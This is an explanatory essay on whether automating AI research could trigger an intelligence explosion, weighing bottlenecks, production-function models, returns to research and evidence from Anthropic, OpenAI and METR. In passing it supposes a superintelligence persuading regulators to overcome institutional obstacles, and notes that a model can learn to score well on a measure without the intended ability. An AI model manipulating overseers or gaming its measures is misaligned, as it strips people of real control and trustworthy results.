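Forethought notes that leading companies had only a few hundred people working on software research in 2025, and that automation could quickly give them the equivalent of millions. A company can run many copies of any model that does the job, so this increase in labour would not require a new kind of AI. Experiments and training runs would still limit the effect, and Forethought cites very speculative estimates that software progress would initially become 2 to 20 times as fast.

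Forethought expects AI to take over different tasks at different times. This would spread out the gains, unless most of them depended on automating the final tasks.

### The last tasks

If AI does a share *f* of the research work *n* times as fast as people, and people do the rest at their old speed, the work as a whole goes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times as fast.

| Share of work done by AI | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI 1,000 times as fast |
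|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

Automating the last 1% of research makes little difference if AI is 10 times as fast as people, but it doubles the speed of research if AI is 100 times as fast, and increases it elevenfold if AI is 1,000 times as fast. The jump is large only if AI has become extremely fast at everything else while people still do the last 1%.

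Economists describe a similar problem for whole economies. In *Automation, Partial and Full*, Growiec finds that partial automation makes the remaining human work more valuable, and the scarcity of that work limits growth. Full automation removes this limit, and machines then replace people instead of complementing them. In a model by Jones and Tonetti, human work improves slowly and continues to hold back output even when machines do most tasks, so growth accelerates only very gradually.

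Christiano answers that people will have stopped being a serious bottleneck by the time they leave the process, because companies can hand over the last tasks before AI does them perfectly. If AI does 90% of the work 100 times as fast as people, with people doing the rest, the work as a whole goes 9.2 times as fast. If AI could do the other 10% only twice as fast as people, after allowing for mistakes and repeated attempts, handing it over would raise the total speed-up to 17 times. At ten times human speed on those tasks, the total would be 53, and at 100 times it would be 100. The total increase would still be large, but it would happen as AI improved at those tasks.

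Yudkowsky thinks gradual change poorly describes how horses disappeared from road transport or people from top-level Go. The description also fails where a poor substitute is worse than none. If a bad decision about which method to use could waste a three-month training run, a company might keep a person in charge until AI was clearly better, and then hand over the decision all at once. Christiano accepts a related exception. He thinks a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people, for reasons unrelated to AI's ability, refused to let it speed up AI research and later changed their minds.

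Even then, the overall pace might barely change, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments. Automating the last tasks would cause a jump in AI progress only if researchers could also shorten their experiments, manage with fewer or run many more at once.

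## The view that bottlenecks will keep the speed-up modest

On the bottleneck view, waiting for experiments is one of several limits that would remain after AI took over all the research. Each improvement would also take more work and compute than the last. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues for this view in detail. He accepts that AI already far outperforms people in some narrow fields, and he expects very fast progress compared with nearly any other technology. But he estimates that the feedback loop, in which better AI helps build better AI, would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He adds that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

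### How strong the loop needs to be

Naam draws on the economic model of Cunningham and colleagues, who ask what happens when AI algorithms become 1% more efficient while human labour and compute stay fixed. Past discoveries can make the next ones harder to find, which slows research, but more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, which speeds it up. If new improvements then arrive more than 1% faster, the growth rate rises without more labour or compute, but if they arrive less than 1% faster, growth gradually slows.

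Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for progress to accelerate in this way, each extra point on the ECI must make AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 9% gains make research 2.4 times as productive, while 15% gains would make it four times as productive. The shortfall they find is less than twofold, far smaller than Naam's, and they see signs that it is shrinking. If engineers overestimate the help they get, the true shortfall is larger.

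Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes two ways AI progress feeds back into research. More capable AI can do a larger share of the tasks, and more efficient AI can do more work on the same chips. In his model, progress accelerates by itself only if both improve fast enough. Capability probably improves fast enough, but efficiency is borderline, and the acceleration occurred in 49% of his simulations, so Naam's figure is one estimate from a wide range.

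A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still greatly speed up progress. In Yudkowsky's calculation, each improvement led to another 0.9 times as large, so the total gain was ten times the first improvement before progress stopped. Naam's estimate is therefore an argument against a runaway process, but does not by itself show that the speed-up will be modest.

### Evidence from inside AI companies

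Naam's case that the loop is weak relies heavily on figures from OpenAI. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) reports that the company used 124 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. That is about 7% more experiments for each doubling of AI use. These figures don't measure the quality of the experiments, which may have improved. But if a shortage of chips limited the number of experiments, the figures still support the bottleneck view.

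He also argues that real research is harder for AI than its test scores suggest, and later data support him. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares two sets of estimates of the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time. One set is based on test scores, and the other on figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. For the same models, the test-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's numbers imply that the companies' figures were only about 12 minutes and 9 minutes, respectively. One objection he lists is that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. If a fifth of them were, even a perfect model could complete only 80%.

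Later evidence gives much less support to his claim that AI progress shows no sign of accelerating. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) describes METR's November assessment of Anthropic. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the company's acceleration in late 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Naam objects that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from the report, so outsiders can't check it. But OpenAI's pretraining loss has also fallen much faster since February 2026.

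Naam's claim that progress needs ever more resources has held up better. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it takes more resources than the last, according to Smith. Naam also cites a report by Anthropic that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining the current pace. But if progress would have slowed by half without AI's help, then AI has already doubled the speed of progress, even though the graph is still a straight line.

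### Why ideas get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence for diminishing returns in research. It treats the rate of progress as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, which is the progress made per researcher. If productivity halves, an industry needs twice as many researchers to keep the same pace.

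Computer chips are their main example. The number of components that fit on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern known as Moore's law. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the decline in each researcher's contribution at about 6.8% a year. At that rate, the industry must double its research staff every ten years to avoid slowing down.

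Bloom and colleagues found research productivity falling everywhere they looked, across many industries, products and companies. Sceptics see no reason for AI to be an exception, since its researchers also tend to make the easiest improvements first. Garicano and Imas fitted an economic model to AI research and concluded that ideas are probably getting harder to find there too.

One reply is that whether progress has become harder depends on what counts as steady progress. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that chips became about 32 million times denser over the period. The latest doubling added tens of millions of times as much density as the first, so it is unsurprising that it took more people.

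A more important reply for AI is that falling research productivity does not prevent acceleration if the research workforce grows fast enough. The 18-fold increase in the chip research workforce is about four doublings. Chip density doubled about 25 times over the same period, or about six times for each doubling of the workforce. Better AI adds research labour, which denser chips did not. If every doubling of density had also doubled the number of researchers, progress in chips could have accelerated sharply even though ideas were getting harder to find.

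Whether this would happen in AI depends partly on how far extra labour can make up for a fixed supply of chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates full automation of AI research with compute held constant. Averaged over a year, progress could easily be more than three times as fast and might be more than ten times as fast, but it would not be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works. Forethought warns against trusting the exact numbers, but the simulations produce a large speed-up even with diminishing returns included.

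### Training time and large numbers of agents

Long training runs limit how often a company can use a better model to build the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time needed to complete this feedback loop once the generation time. Growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. With three-month training runs, a company could complete at most four generations a year. If each generation doubled AI's abilities, those abilities would grow 16-fold in a year, which is very fast but not unlimited.

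However, companies could shorten the generation time. A compute multiplier of 4 would let them get the same result in about three weeks instead of three months, but they would have to choose between doing that and training a better model in the original time. Later stages of training are also much shorter than the full run, and changes to the surrounding software need no training.

Methods that work well only at large scale are harder to test in small experiments. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) raises this problem for AI researchers with small experiment budgets, and gives the Transformer as an example. But the Transformer's lead over the LSTM was already growing in training runs hundreds of millions of times smaller than GPT-4's, so researchers could have seen the trend before paying for a large run.

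Running more agents also brings diminishing returns, because they have to coordinate and may duplicate each other's work. Naam argues that extra agents mostly help AI solve problems faster and do much less to help it solve harder ones. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475* that, according to an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, ten times as many agents achieve only what a single agent could with three to five times as many tokens. If that rate held, a million agents would match one agent with roughly 700 to 16,000 times as many tokens.

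Ord had hoped that agents would lose more efficiency to coordination. They seem to coordinate about as well as human teams, well enough that large groups of them could make an intelligence explosion more likely. Naam thinks the gains from adding agents may level off on the hardest problems. One possible counterexample is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids, which many people credit to a large group of agents. But the underlying model may deserve much of the credit, and AI research also requires experiments, which a mathematical proof does not.

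### Work that is hard to check

AI has improved fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as writing code that passes a test. Research also involves choices that nobody can check quickly, such as which question is worth a year's work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This is direct evidence of a weakness at open-ended research, but an AI can find a better training method without being able to write a good paper about it.

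In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) replies that AI research is unusually easy to check. For example, pretraining loss shows directly whether a new method has improved pretraining. Researchers could also measure how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether an AI trained only on texts up to 1700 can work out general relativity. Patel adds that methods developed for one task often help with many others. Researchers invented the Transformer for translation and first used reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems.

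Cindy Wu objects that finding a good measure is most of the work, because a model can learn to score well without gaining the intended ability. Patel's answer works best for pretraining, where the measure is already well established, and is less convincing for long projects whose success becomes clear only at the end. Cunningham and colleagues also consider whether AI could improve rapidly on tests of AI research without improving as much at other valuable work. Patel accepts that today's models are narrow in this way, and notes that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematics problems but can't replace his video editor. But he expects faster AI research to produce more general systems within about a year.

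### People and institutions

Coordination among people may also hold back research. Narayanan argued in September 2026 that automating tasks is different from automating the whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. He expects companies to give AI any work they can specify clearly, leaving people with the essential but hard-to-define work in between. He points to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. They release software moderately faster, but it is unclear whether users are better off. Researchers who rely on similar models may also end up with similar ideas.

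AI companies may escape some of these problems, because they can test a new training method in their own data centres without waiting for customers to adopt it. METR's assessment suggests that AI has sped up Anthropic's overall progress as well as individual tasks. And as Christiano argues, companies can hand the remaining human work to AI before it can do that work perfectly.

Narayanan thinks the human bottleneck is worth keeping because it helps people stay in control, and he suggests that governments regulate fully automated AI research. OpenAI has likewise said that developers should not pursue such research until they can do it safely. But a limit that people choose to keep can end abruptly if they change their minds. This is one of the few situations in which Christiano expects a sudden takeoff.

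Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI's capabilities will keep improving quickly, but they expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI transforms society. For example, an AI might discover a drug quickly, but clinical trials would still take years. They want to find out whether computer simulations and changes to regulation could safely shorten them. Two of them had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

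People who expect superintelligence to quickly transform the world reply that it would overcome these obstacles too. An AI that could persuade regulators or build its own laboratories might do so, but it would have to exist first. A simpler reply is that a new training method needs no clinical trial, so slow institutions could delay AI's effects on medicine without slowing AI research.

### Doubts about speed, jumps and effects on the world

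*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates the claim that AI will soon automate most AI research from the claims that this will quickly produce superintelligence and that superintelligence will quickly transform the world. Each claim is about both direction and speed, so someone can agree on the direction but expect progress to take much longer.

Someone can doubt that AI progress will be fast, that it will come in jumps, or that it will quickly affect society and the economy, without doubting the other two. Naam doubts that AI research will accelerate without limit but is open to breakthroughs. A single new learning method could cause a jump even if the feedback loop between better AI and faster research were weak. Christiano doubts that there will be large jumps but expects very fast progress. Kapoor and colleagues expect rapid gains in capability and slower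 change in society. Yudkowsky expects a jump in capability but little effect on economic growth before it.

Smith takes no side on whether an intelligence explosion will happen. In his introduction to Naam's essay, he says he expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" either way.

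## How faster research turns into faster AI progress

If AI lets researchers work ten times as fast, AI progress as a whole might become twice as fast, or only 1.4 times as fast, depending on how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of experiment compute. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Economists have standard models for both problems, and in 2025 and 2026 several researchers applied them to AI companies.

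### Labour and experiment compute

Software progress takes labour, which people or AI systems can supply, and compute for experiments. A production function is a formula for how much output a given amount of each input yields. Economists call the simplest common one Cobb–Douglas:

software progress = labour<sup>*a*</sup> × experiment compute<sup>1 − *a*</sup>

The exponent *a* is labour's share. If labour and experiments matter equally, *a* is 0.5 and the formula takes the square root of each. A tenfold labour speed-up with no extra experiment compute then makes software progress about 3.2 times (√10) as fast. Doubling the pace requires a fourfold labour speed-up.

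A company's budget gives a clue to the real shares. A company that wants the most research for its money will move spending between staff and chips until an extra dollar buys the same amount of progress either way. Cunningham and colleagues show that each input's share of the budget then equals its exponent. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. At that share, the tenfold speed-up would make software progress only 2.2 times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses a labour share of 0.55, which gives 3.5 times.

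Cobb–Douglas sets no limit on how much extra labour can speed up software progress. Enough labour could make progress a thousand times as fast on the same chips, which is hard to believe. In a July 2026 note, the METR researcher Thomas Kwa compares inputs that must be used together to left and right shoes, and inputs that can replace each other to butter and margarine. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is 0 for left and right shoes and 1 for Cobb–Douglas. Inputs are called complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

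A harmonic mean with equal weights has an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, which makes labour and experiments strong complements. It describes a project that initially spends half its time on work and half waiting for results. Speeding up the work tenfold makes the whole project 1.8 times as fast, and even infinitely fast work would make it only twice as fast.

That ceiling depends on how much research time is spent waiting for experiments. Research can go at most 5 times faster if experiments take a fifth of the time, and 1.25 times faster if they take four fifths. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports that most AI researchers interviewed named the time experiments take to run as the main limit on faster progress. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips. These answers suggest a low ceiling, but researchers with far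 more labour would probably run different experiments. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson expect AI systems doing research to remove bugs before each run, stop runs as soon as the result is clear and get more out of the data afterwards.

### Adding the growth of training compute

Overall progress also includes the growth of training compute. Suppose training compute and compute multipliers each grow fourfold a year, so that effective compute grows 16-fold and software accounts for half of progress. If software progress becomes 3.16 times as fast, the multipliers grow about 80-fold (4<sup>3.16</sup>) in a year. Training compute still grows fourfold, so effective compute grows about 320-fold. That growth would have taken about 2.1 years at the old rate, so overall progress is about 2.1 times as fast. Averaging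 the two speeds gives the same answer: (3.16 + 1)/2 ≈ 2.1.

| Labour speed-up | Software progress, equal shares | Overall speed-up | Software progress, strong complements | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| No limit | No limit | No limit | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The two assumptions give almost the same result with a labour speed-up of 2, but very different results with a speed-up of 100. Past speed-ups were small, so they provide little evidence about which assumption will hold once AI does most of the research.

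A large gain in one part of a researcher's job produces a much smaller gain in overall AI progress. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and that AI helps with nothing else. Under these assumptions, producing eight times as much code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. With Greenblatt's exponent, research progress is then 1.77 times as fast. If software accounts for half of all progress, overall progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. The true figures would be lower if AI writes longer code to do the same job, and higher if it also helps with other tasks.

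Kwa's estimate of 2.8 hardly depends on whether coding and other work are complements or substitutes. It stays between 2.75 and 2.91 for any elasticity of substitution (σ) between 0.5 and 2. If they were strong complements, researchers would have moved their time from coding to other tasks. AI would then have to be more than 20 times as fast as people at coding to explain the eightfold rise, and the time this freed would make up for the lower value of extra code.

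### Working backwards from a doubled pace

The same formulas can convert an observed overall speed-up into the labour speed-up behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's AI capabilities had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before. Cotra (2026) starts from this finding in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If training compute grew no faster than before, software must account for the whole increase. Software progress would have to be three times as fast if it used to be half of all progress, because (3 + 1)/2 = 2, and 2.5 times as fast if it used to be two thirds.

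Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. With equal shares for labour and experiment compute, the labour speed-up is the square of that number, or 4 to 9.

Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more research effort. If the extra progress so far has made each further improvement 20% harder, research effort must rise by 20%. If experiment compute grows no faster than before, and labour and compute contribute equally to research effort, that takes 44% more labour. A required speed-up of 7 then becomes about 10. Cotra also estimates that a speed-up of about 10 would be needed after several months of faster progress, though she considers substantially higher or lower figures plausible.

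Kwa put the doubling point at a labour speed-up of only about 3.5. He used Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 instead of 0.5, but that explains little of the gap. The gap arises mainly because Kwa's formula has no separate term for growth in training compute.

| Software's share of earlier progress | Software speed-up needed to double overall progress | Labour speed-up, exponent 0.5 | Labour speed-up, exponent 0.55 |
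|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Two thirds | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| Half | 3 | 9 | 7.4 |

Kwa reads Anthropic's figure for its own speed-up as excluding gains from extra compute, which would mean that only research output has to double. However, METR's finding rests on an index of AI capabilities that rises with training compute as well as with better software, so Cotra's conversion fits it better. Redwood Research's figures also suggest a separate term for training compute. Redwood estimated that a fourfold labour speed-up would produce an overall speed-up of 1.75, while the formula with an exponent of 0.55 gives 2.1 without that term. The lower number is about right if software accounts for two thirds of progress.

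Cotra also assumes that experiment compute stayed on its earlier trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more, because faster researchers can use more experiments. If labour and experiment compute have equal shares, tripling software progress takes a ninefold labour speed-up when compute stays on trend, but only a sixfold one when the company has 1.5 times as much compute as the trend implies. Tripling both inputs would also be enough. Tadepalli calculates that such a build-up would cut AI's share of the acceleration from METR's estimate of 80% to less than half.

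Squaring also magnifies any error in the measured pace. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If software accounts for half of progress and the shares are equal, those limits correspond to labour speed-ups of 2.6 and 25, before allowing for diminishing returns. Lifland and colleagues attribute a speed-up of 1.7 to AI alone, which corresponds to a labour speed-up of about 6.

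### Can labour replace experiments?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The elasticity σ is the percentage rise in compute per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. It is high if a company can easily replace staff with compute, and close to zero if the company needs both in fixed proportions. Whitfill and Wu combined estimates of headcount, wages, chip rental prices and training compute into 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

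Their baseline estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. But larger models may need larger experiments, so they also tried counting near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, dividing each company's research compute by the compute used to train its models. This gave an estimate of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would make labour and compute perfect complements, like left and right shoes.

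The two versions disagree because compute became much cheaper while training runs became much larger. Companies bought far more compute per employee as its price fell relative to wages, which makes compute look like an easy substitute for staff. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still put a growing share of their spending into compute, as we would expect if extra staff could not replace experiments.

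The benefit of better algorithms depends on which version is correct. An improvement that halves the compute for every training run lets a company run twice as many experiments of a given size. But the company can also use it to train a stronger model on the same chips, and experiments that match the stronger model need no less compute than before. On the near-frontier version, better algorithms therefore do not relieve the shortage.

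Small experiments could ease the compute bottleneck if researchers learn to predict the results of large training runs from them. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. A fixed ability to make such predictions doesn't change σ, because it multiplies the number of useful experiments by the same factor every year. But if AI researchers became steadily better at them, the number of useful experiments would grow even on a fixed stock of chips.

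Neither estimate of σ deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. That assumption holds constant the number of near-frontier experiments, one of the inputs whose effect they wanted to measure. It also conflicts with the later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, which implies nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs. Using the wrong ratio could bias both results if the true ratio changed over time, but not if it stayed constant.

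The baseline version uses somewhat better data. However, if it were correct, accounting for training compute should not have changed the result, but doing so changed the result completely. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

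### When progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips

So far, the labour speed-up has been a fixed number. After full automation it would keep growing, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the software further. But each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Which effect is stronger depends on the returns to research, *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research up to that point) doubles.

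If the number of AI researchers doubles each time efficiency doubles, the next doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the last when it needs three times as much research, and three quarters as long when it needs 1.5 times as much. In general, if each doubling needs 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much research as the one before, the time per doubling changes by a factor of 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>/2. Progress accelerates only if this factor is below 1, which requires *r* to be above 1.

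Small differences in *r* add up over many doublings. The table shows how long software efficiency would take to double ten times, a 1,024-fold increase, if the first doubling took six months.

| *r* | Time for each doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 13% less than the last | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 1 | Same as the last | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.83 | 15% more than the last | 21 months | 121 months |

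With an *r* of 1.25, all doublings after the tenth would fit into the following year, and efficiency would become infinite. In reality, *r* must fall as software approaches the limit of what a fixed stock of chips can do. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives human population as a historical example of acceleration. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million and 660 years to double again, and the next three doublings took 140, 60 and 40 years. More people produced more food and more ideas for growing it. Population growth has since slowed, so a long acceleration can end well short of infinity.

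The starting pace matters as much as *r*. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which full automation shortens the first doubling to one month. Ten doublings would then take about 6, 10 or 20 months for the three values of *r* in the table. Even the slowing case would finish sooner than the accelerating case that starts with a six-month doubling.

This calculation assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the amount of useful research, even with no more chips for experiments. How far that holds depends on σ. If *r* is 1.4, each doubling of software needs 1.64 times as much research effort as the last. The next table shows the effect of doubling the number of AI researchers while experiment compute stays fixed.

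| Labour and experiment compute | Growth in research effort | Time for the next doubling of software |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Close to 2-fold once labour is abundant | 18% less |
| Cobb–Douglas, equal shares | 1.41-fold | 16% more |
| Complements | Close to none once labour is abundant | 64% more |

With equal shares, progress would accelerate only if *r* were above 2. Whitfill and Wu show that with complements, progress can accelerate without limit only if improvements get easier to find as software improves. In that case, a constant staff of human researchers would also eventually produce an explosion, which they find fairly implausible. Predicting acceleration therefore requires knowing σ as well as *r*.

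### Estimates of the returns to research

Eth and Davidson estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For algorithms in general, the median gain on large problems was 28% a year. The numbers of programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year, which makes *r* about 4. Most of their other estimates come from work by Epoch AI.

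| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method for allocating limited resources | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | 4 |

Of these fields, Eth and Davidson give the most weight to image recognition because it is the closest to frontier AI. Its 90% interval for *r* is 0.8 to 2.4. They then adjust upwards for two reasons. Better training methods combine with faster ways of running a model and better surrounding software, which could double *r*. Capability gains could double it again, since a model that can do new kinds of research is worth more than a cheaper copy of the old one. Their best guess for AI software is an *r* of about 1 to 4.

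They reduce this estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips, because all the historical gains came while computing power was growing, which allowed more experiments and opened up methods that work only at larger scales. The reduced range already accounts for the shortage of experiments, so the threshold for acceleration is still 1, the midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale.

The adjustments are the weakest part of the estimate. The two doublings and the reduction for fixed compute are all guesses, and together they affect the result more than the measured figure does. The measurements have problems too. The number of researchers is a rough guide to research effort because it ignores changes in their quality and equipment. The image recognition figure measures how efficiently developers can train a system, but the feedback loop depends on how many copies they can run and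 how good those copies are.

Davidson and colleagues cite a later central estimate of 1.2 for *r*, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If *r* were 0.4, a first doubling that took one month would be followed by one that took almost three months and another that took eight, so software would improve about eightfold in the first year. If *r* were 3.6, all further doublings would fit within three months unless *r* fell. Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 50% chance that software alone could sustain accelerating progress, leaving aside any human decision to slow it down. That estimate is reasonable given how uncertain the evidence is.

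### Putting the loop into measurable terms

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to accelerate progress, rather than estimating σ and *r* for a future with full automation. They multiply three quantities: how much software improves for a given rise in research effort, how much capability improves with better software, and how much research effort rises with better capability. If the product is above 1, progress can accelerate without growth in human labour or compute. The doubled pace at Anthropic does not show whether the product is above 1, because most companies' staff and chips have also been growing.

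Their threshold of 15% more research productivity per ECI point follows from the first two quantities. They assume that software efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so doubling effort doubles efficiency. Doubling efficiency raises a model's ECI score by about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort, which requires it to grow by roughly 15% per point.

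The result depends on how fast software has been improving. The tripling refers to pretraining alone. Epoch AI's best guess for all stages of training is a tenfold gain each year, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. The observed gain of about 9% a point would then be enough to sustain acceleration.

But the 9% is probably too high for this comparison. It comes from engineers' reports that their own productivity rose fourfold over 16 ECI points. Cunningham and colleagues note that total research effort tends to rise by less, since labour is only one input. If labour made up half of the inputs, total effort would only have doubled, or grown by about 4% per point, which is below even the lower threshold. Their conclusion that the loop was not yet self-sustaining therefore holds after both corrections, although the latest models may have a much stronger effect than the 16-point average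 suggests.

Nobody outside the AI companies can measure the loop's current strength well. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much these companies spend on running AI for research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume in their calculation. If so, each unit of effort would be producing less progress than they estimate.

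A shortage of training compute could stop the loop even if AI researchers never ran out of ideas. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the gain from better algorithms has grown with the size of the training run. In an extreme case, algorithms could multiply a model's capability by at most the number of units of training compute. With 100 units of compute, they could then raise capability to at most 100 × 100 = 10,000 units. However, the historical pattern may partly exist because researchers expected to have more chips every year, which gave them good reason to look for methods that work best at large scale. With a fixed stock of chips, they would look for other kinds of improvement.

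*When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) provides a general way to combine feedback loops. Cunningham and colleagues use it to add the effects of money. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. Loops that are each too weak to sustain acceleration alone can sustain it together.

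Suppose that 1% better software speeds up further software improvements by 0.8% and the addition of new chips by 0.3%. Suppose also that 1% more chips speeds up software improvements by 0.5% and the addition of new chips by 0.6%. Neither software nor chips could sustain acceleration alone, because 0.8 and 0.6 are both below 1. But if software improves by 1% and the stock of chips grows by 0.6%, software improvements arrive 0.8% + 0.3% = 1.1% faster, and new chips arrive 0.3% + 0.36% = 0.66% faster. Both rates rise by a larger percentage than the stocks they add to, so growth accelerates.

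In the paper's general version, a table records how each input affects the growth of every other. For acceleration, the table's largest eigenvalue, the common factor by which the growth of all the inputs responds, must be above 1. In the example, it is 1.1. This condition does not measure how long each round takes. New chips take far longer to arrive than better software, so a combined loop could accelerate and still take years to produce large gains.

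## How much AI is speeding up AI research now

The strength of these loops today depends on how much AI already speeds up research. The companies that build AI hold most of the evidence, and every way of measuring the speedup has weaknesses. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracking several measures together, such as staff surveys, controlled trials and how researchers divide their time.

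Staff estimates and counts of code are the easiest figures to collect but the hardest to interpret. Controlled trials are more reliable in principle, but the existing ones tested outdated tools. Anthropic's records of the tasks Claude completes are more recent. The best evidence comes from METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic's internal data in 2026.

### Merged code

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main software, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which also counts scripts and experimental code.

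Redwood Research points out that the share of work AI does is hard to convert into a research speedup. Campbell (2026) reports another such share in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. If Claude did that 26% instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go 1.35 times as fast. If it also made people three times as fast at the rest, research would go about four times as fast.

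Code per engineer is a better guide. At Anthropic, it had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. It was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose more steeply in 2026, when Claude could work alone for longer. AI is the likely cause, given the timing, and hiring cannot explain a rise in output per person.

Anthropic accepts that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Many of the company's staff thought Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and reached about the same quality only in 2026.

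AI also makes it practical to do work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not have happened without AI, so the fixes were probably worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's normal work.

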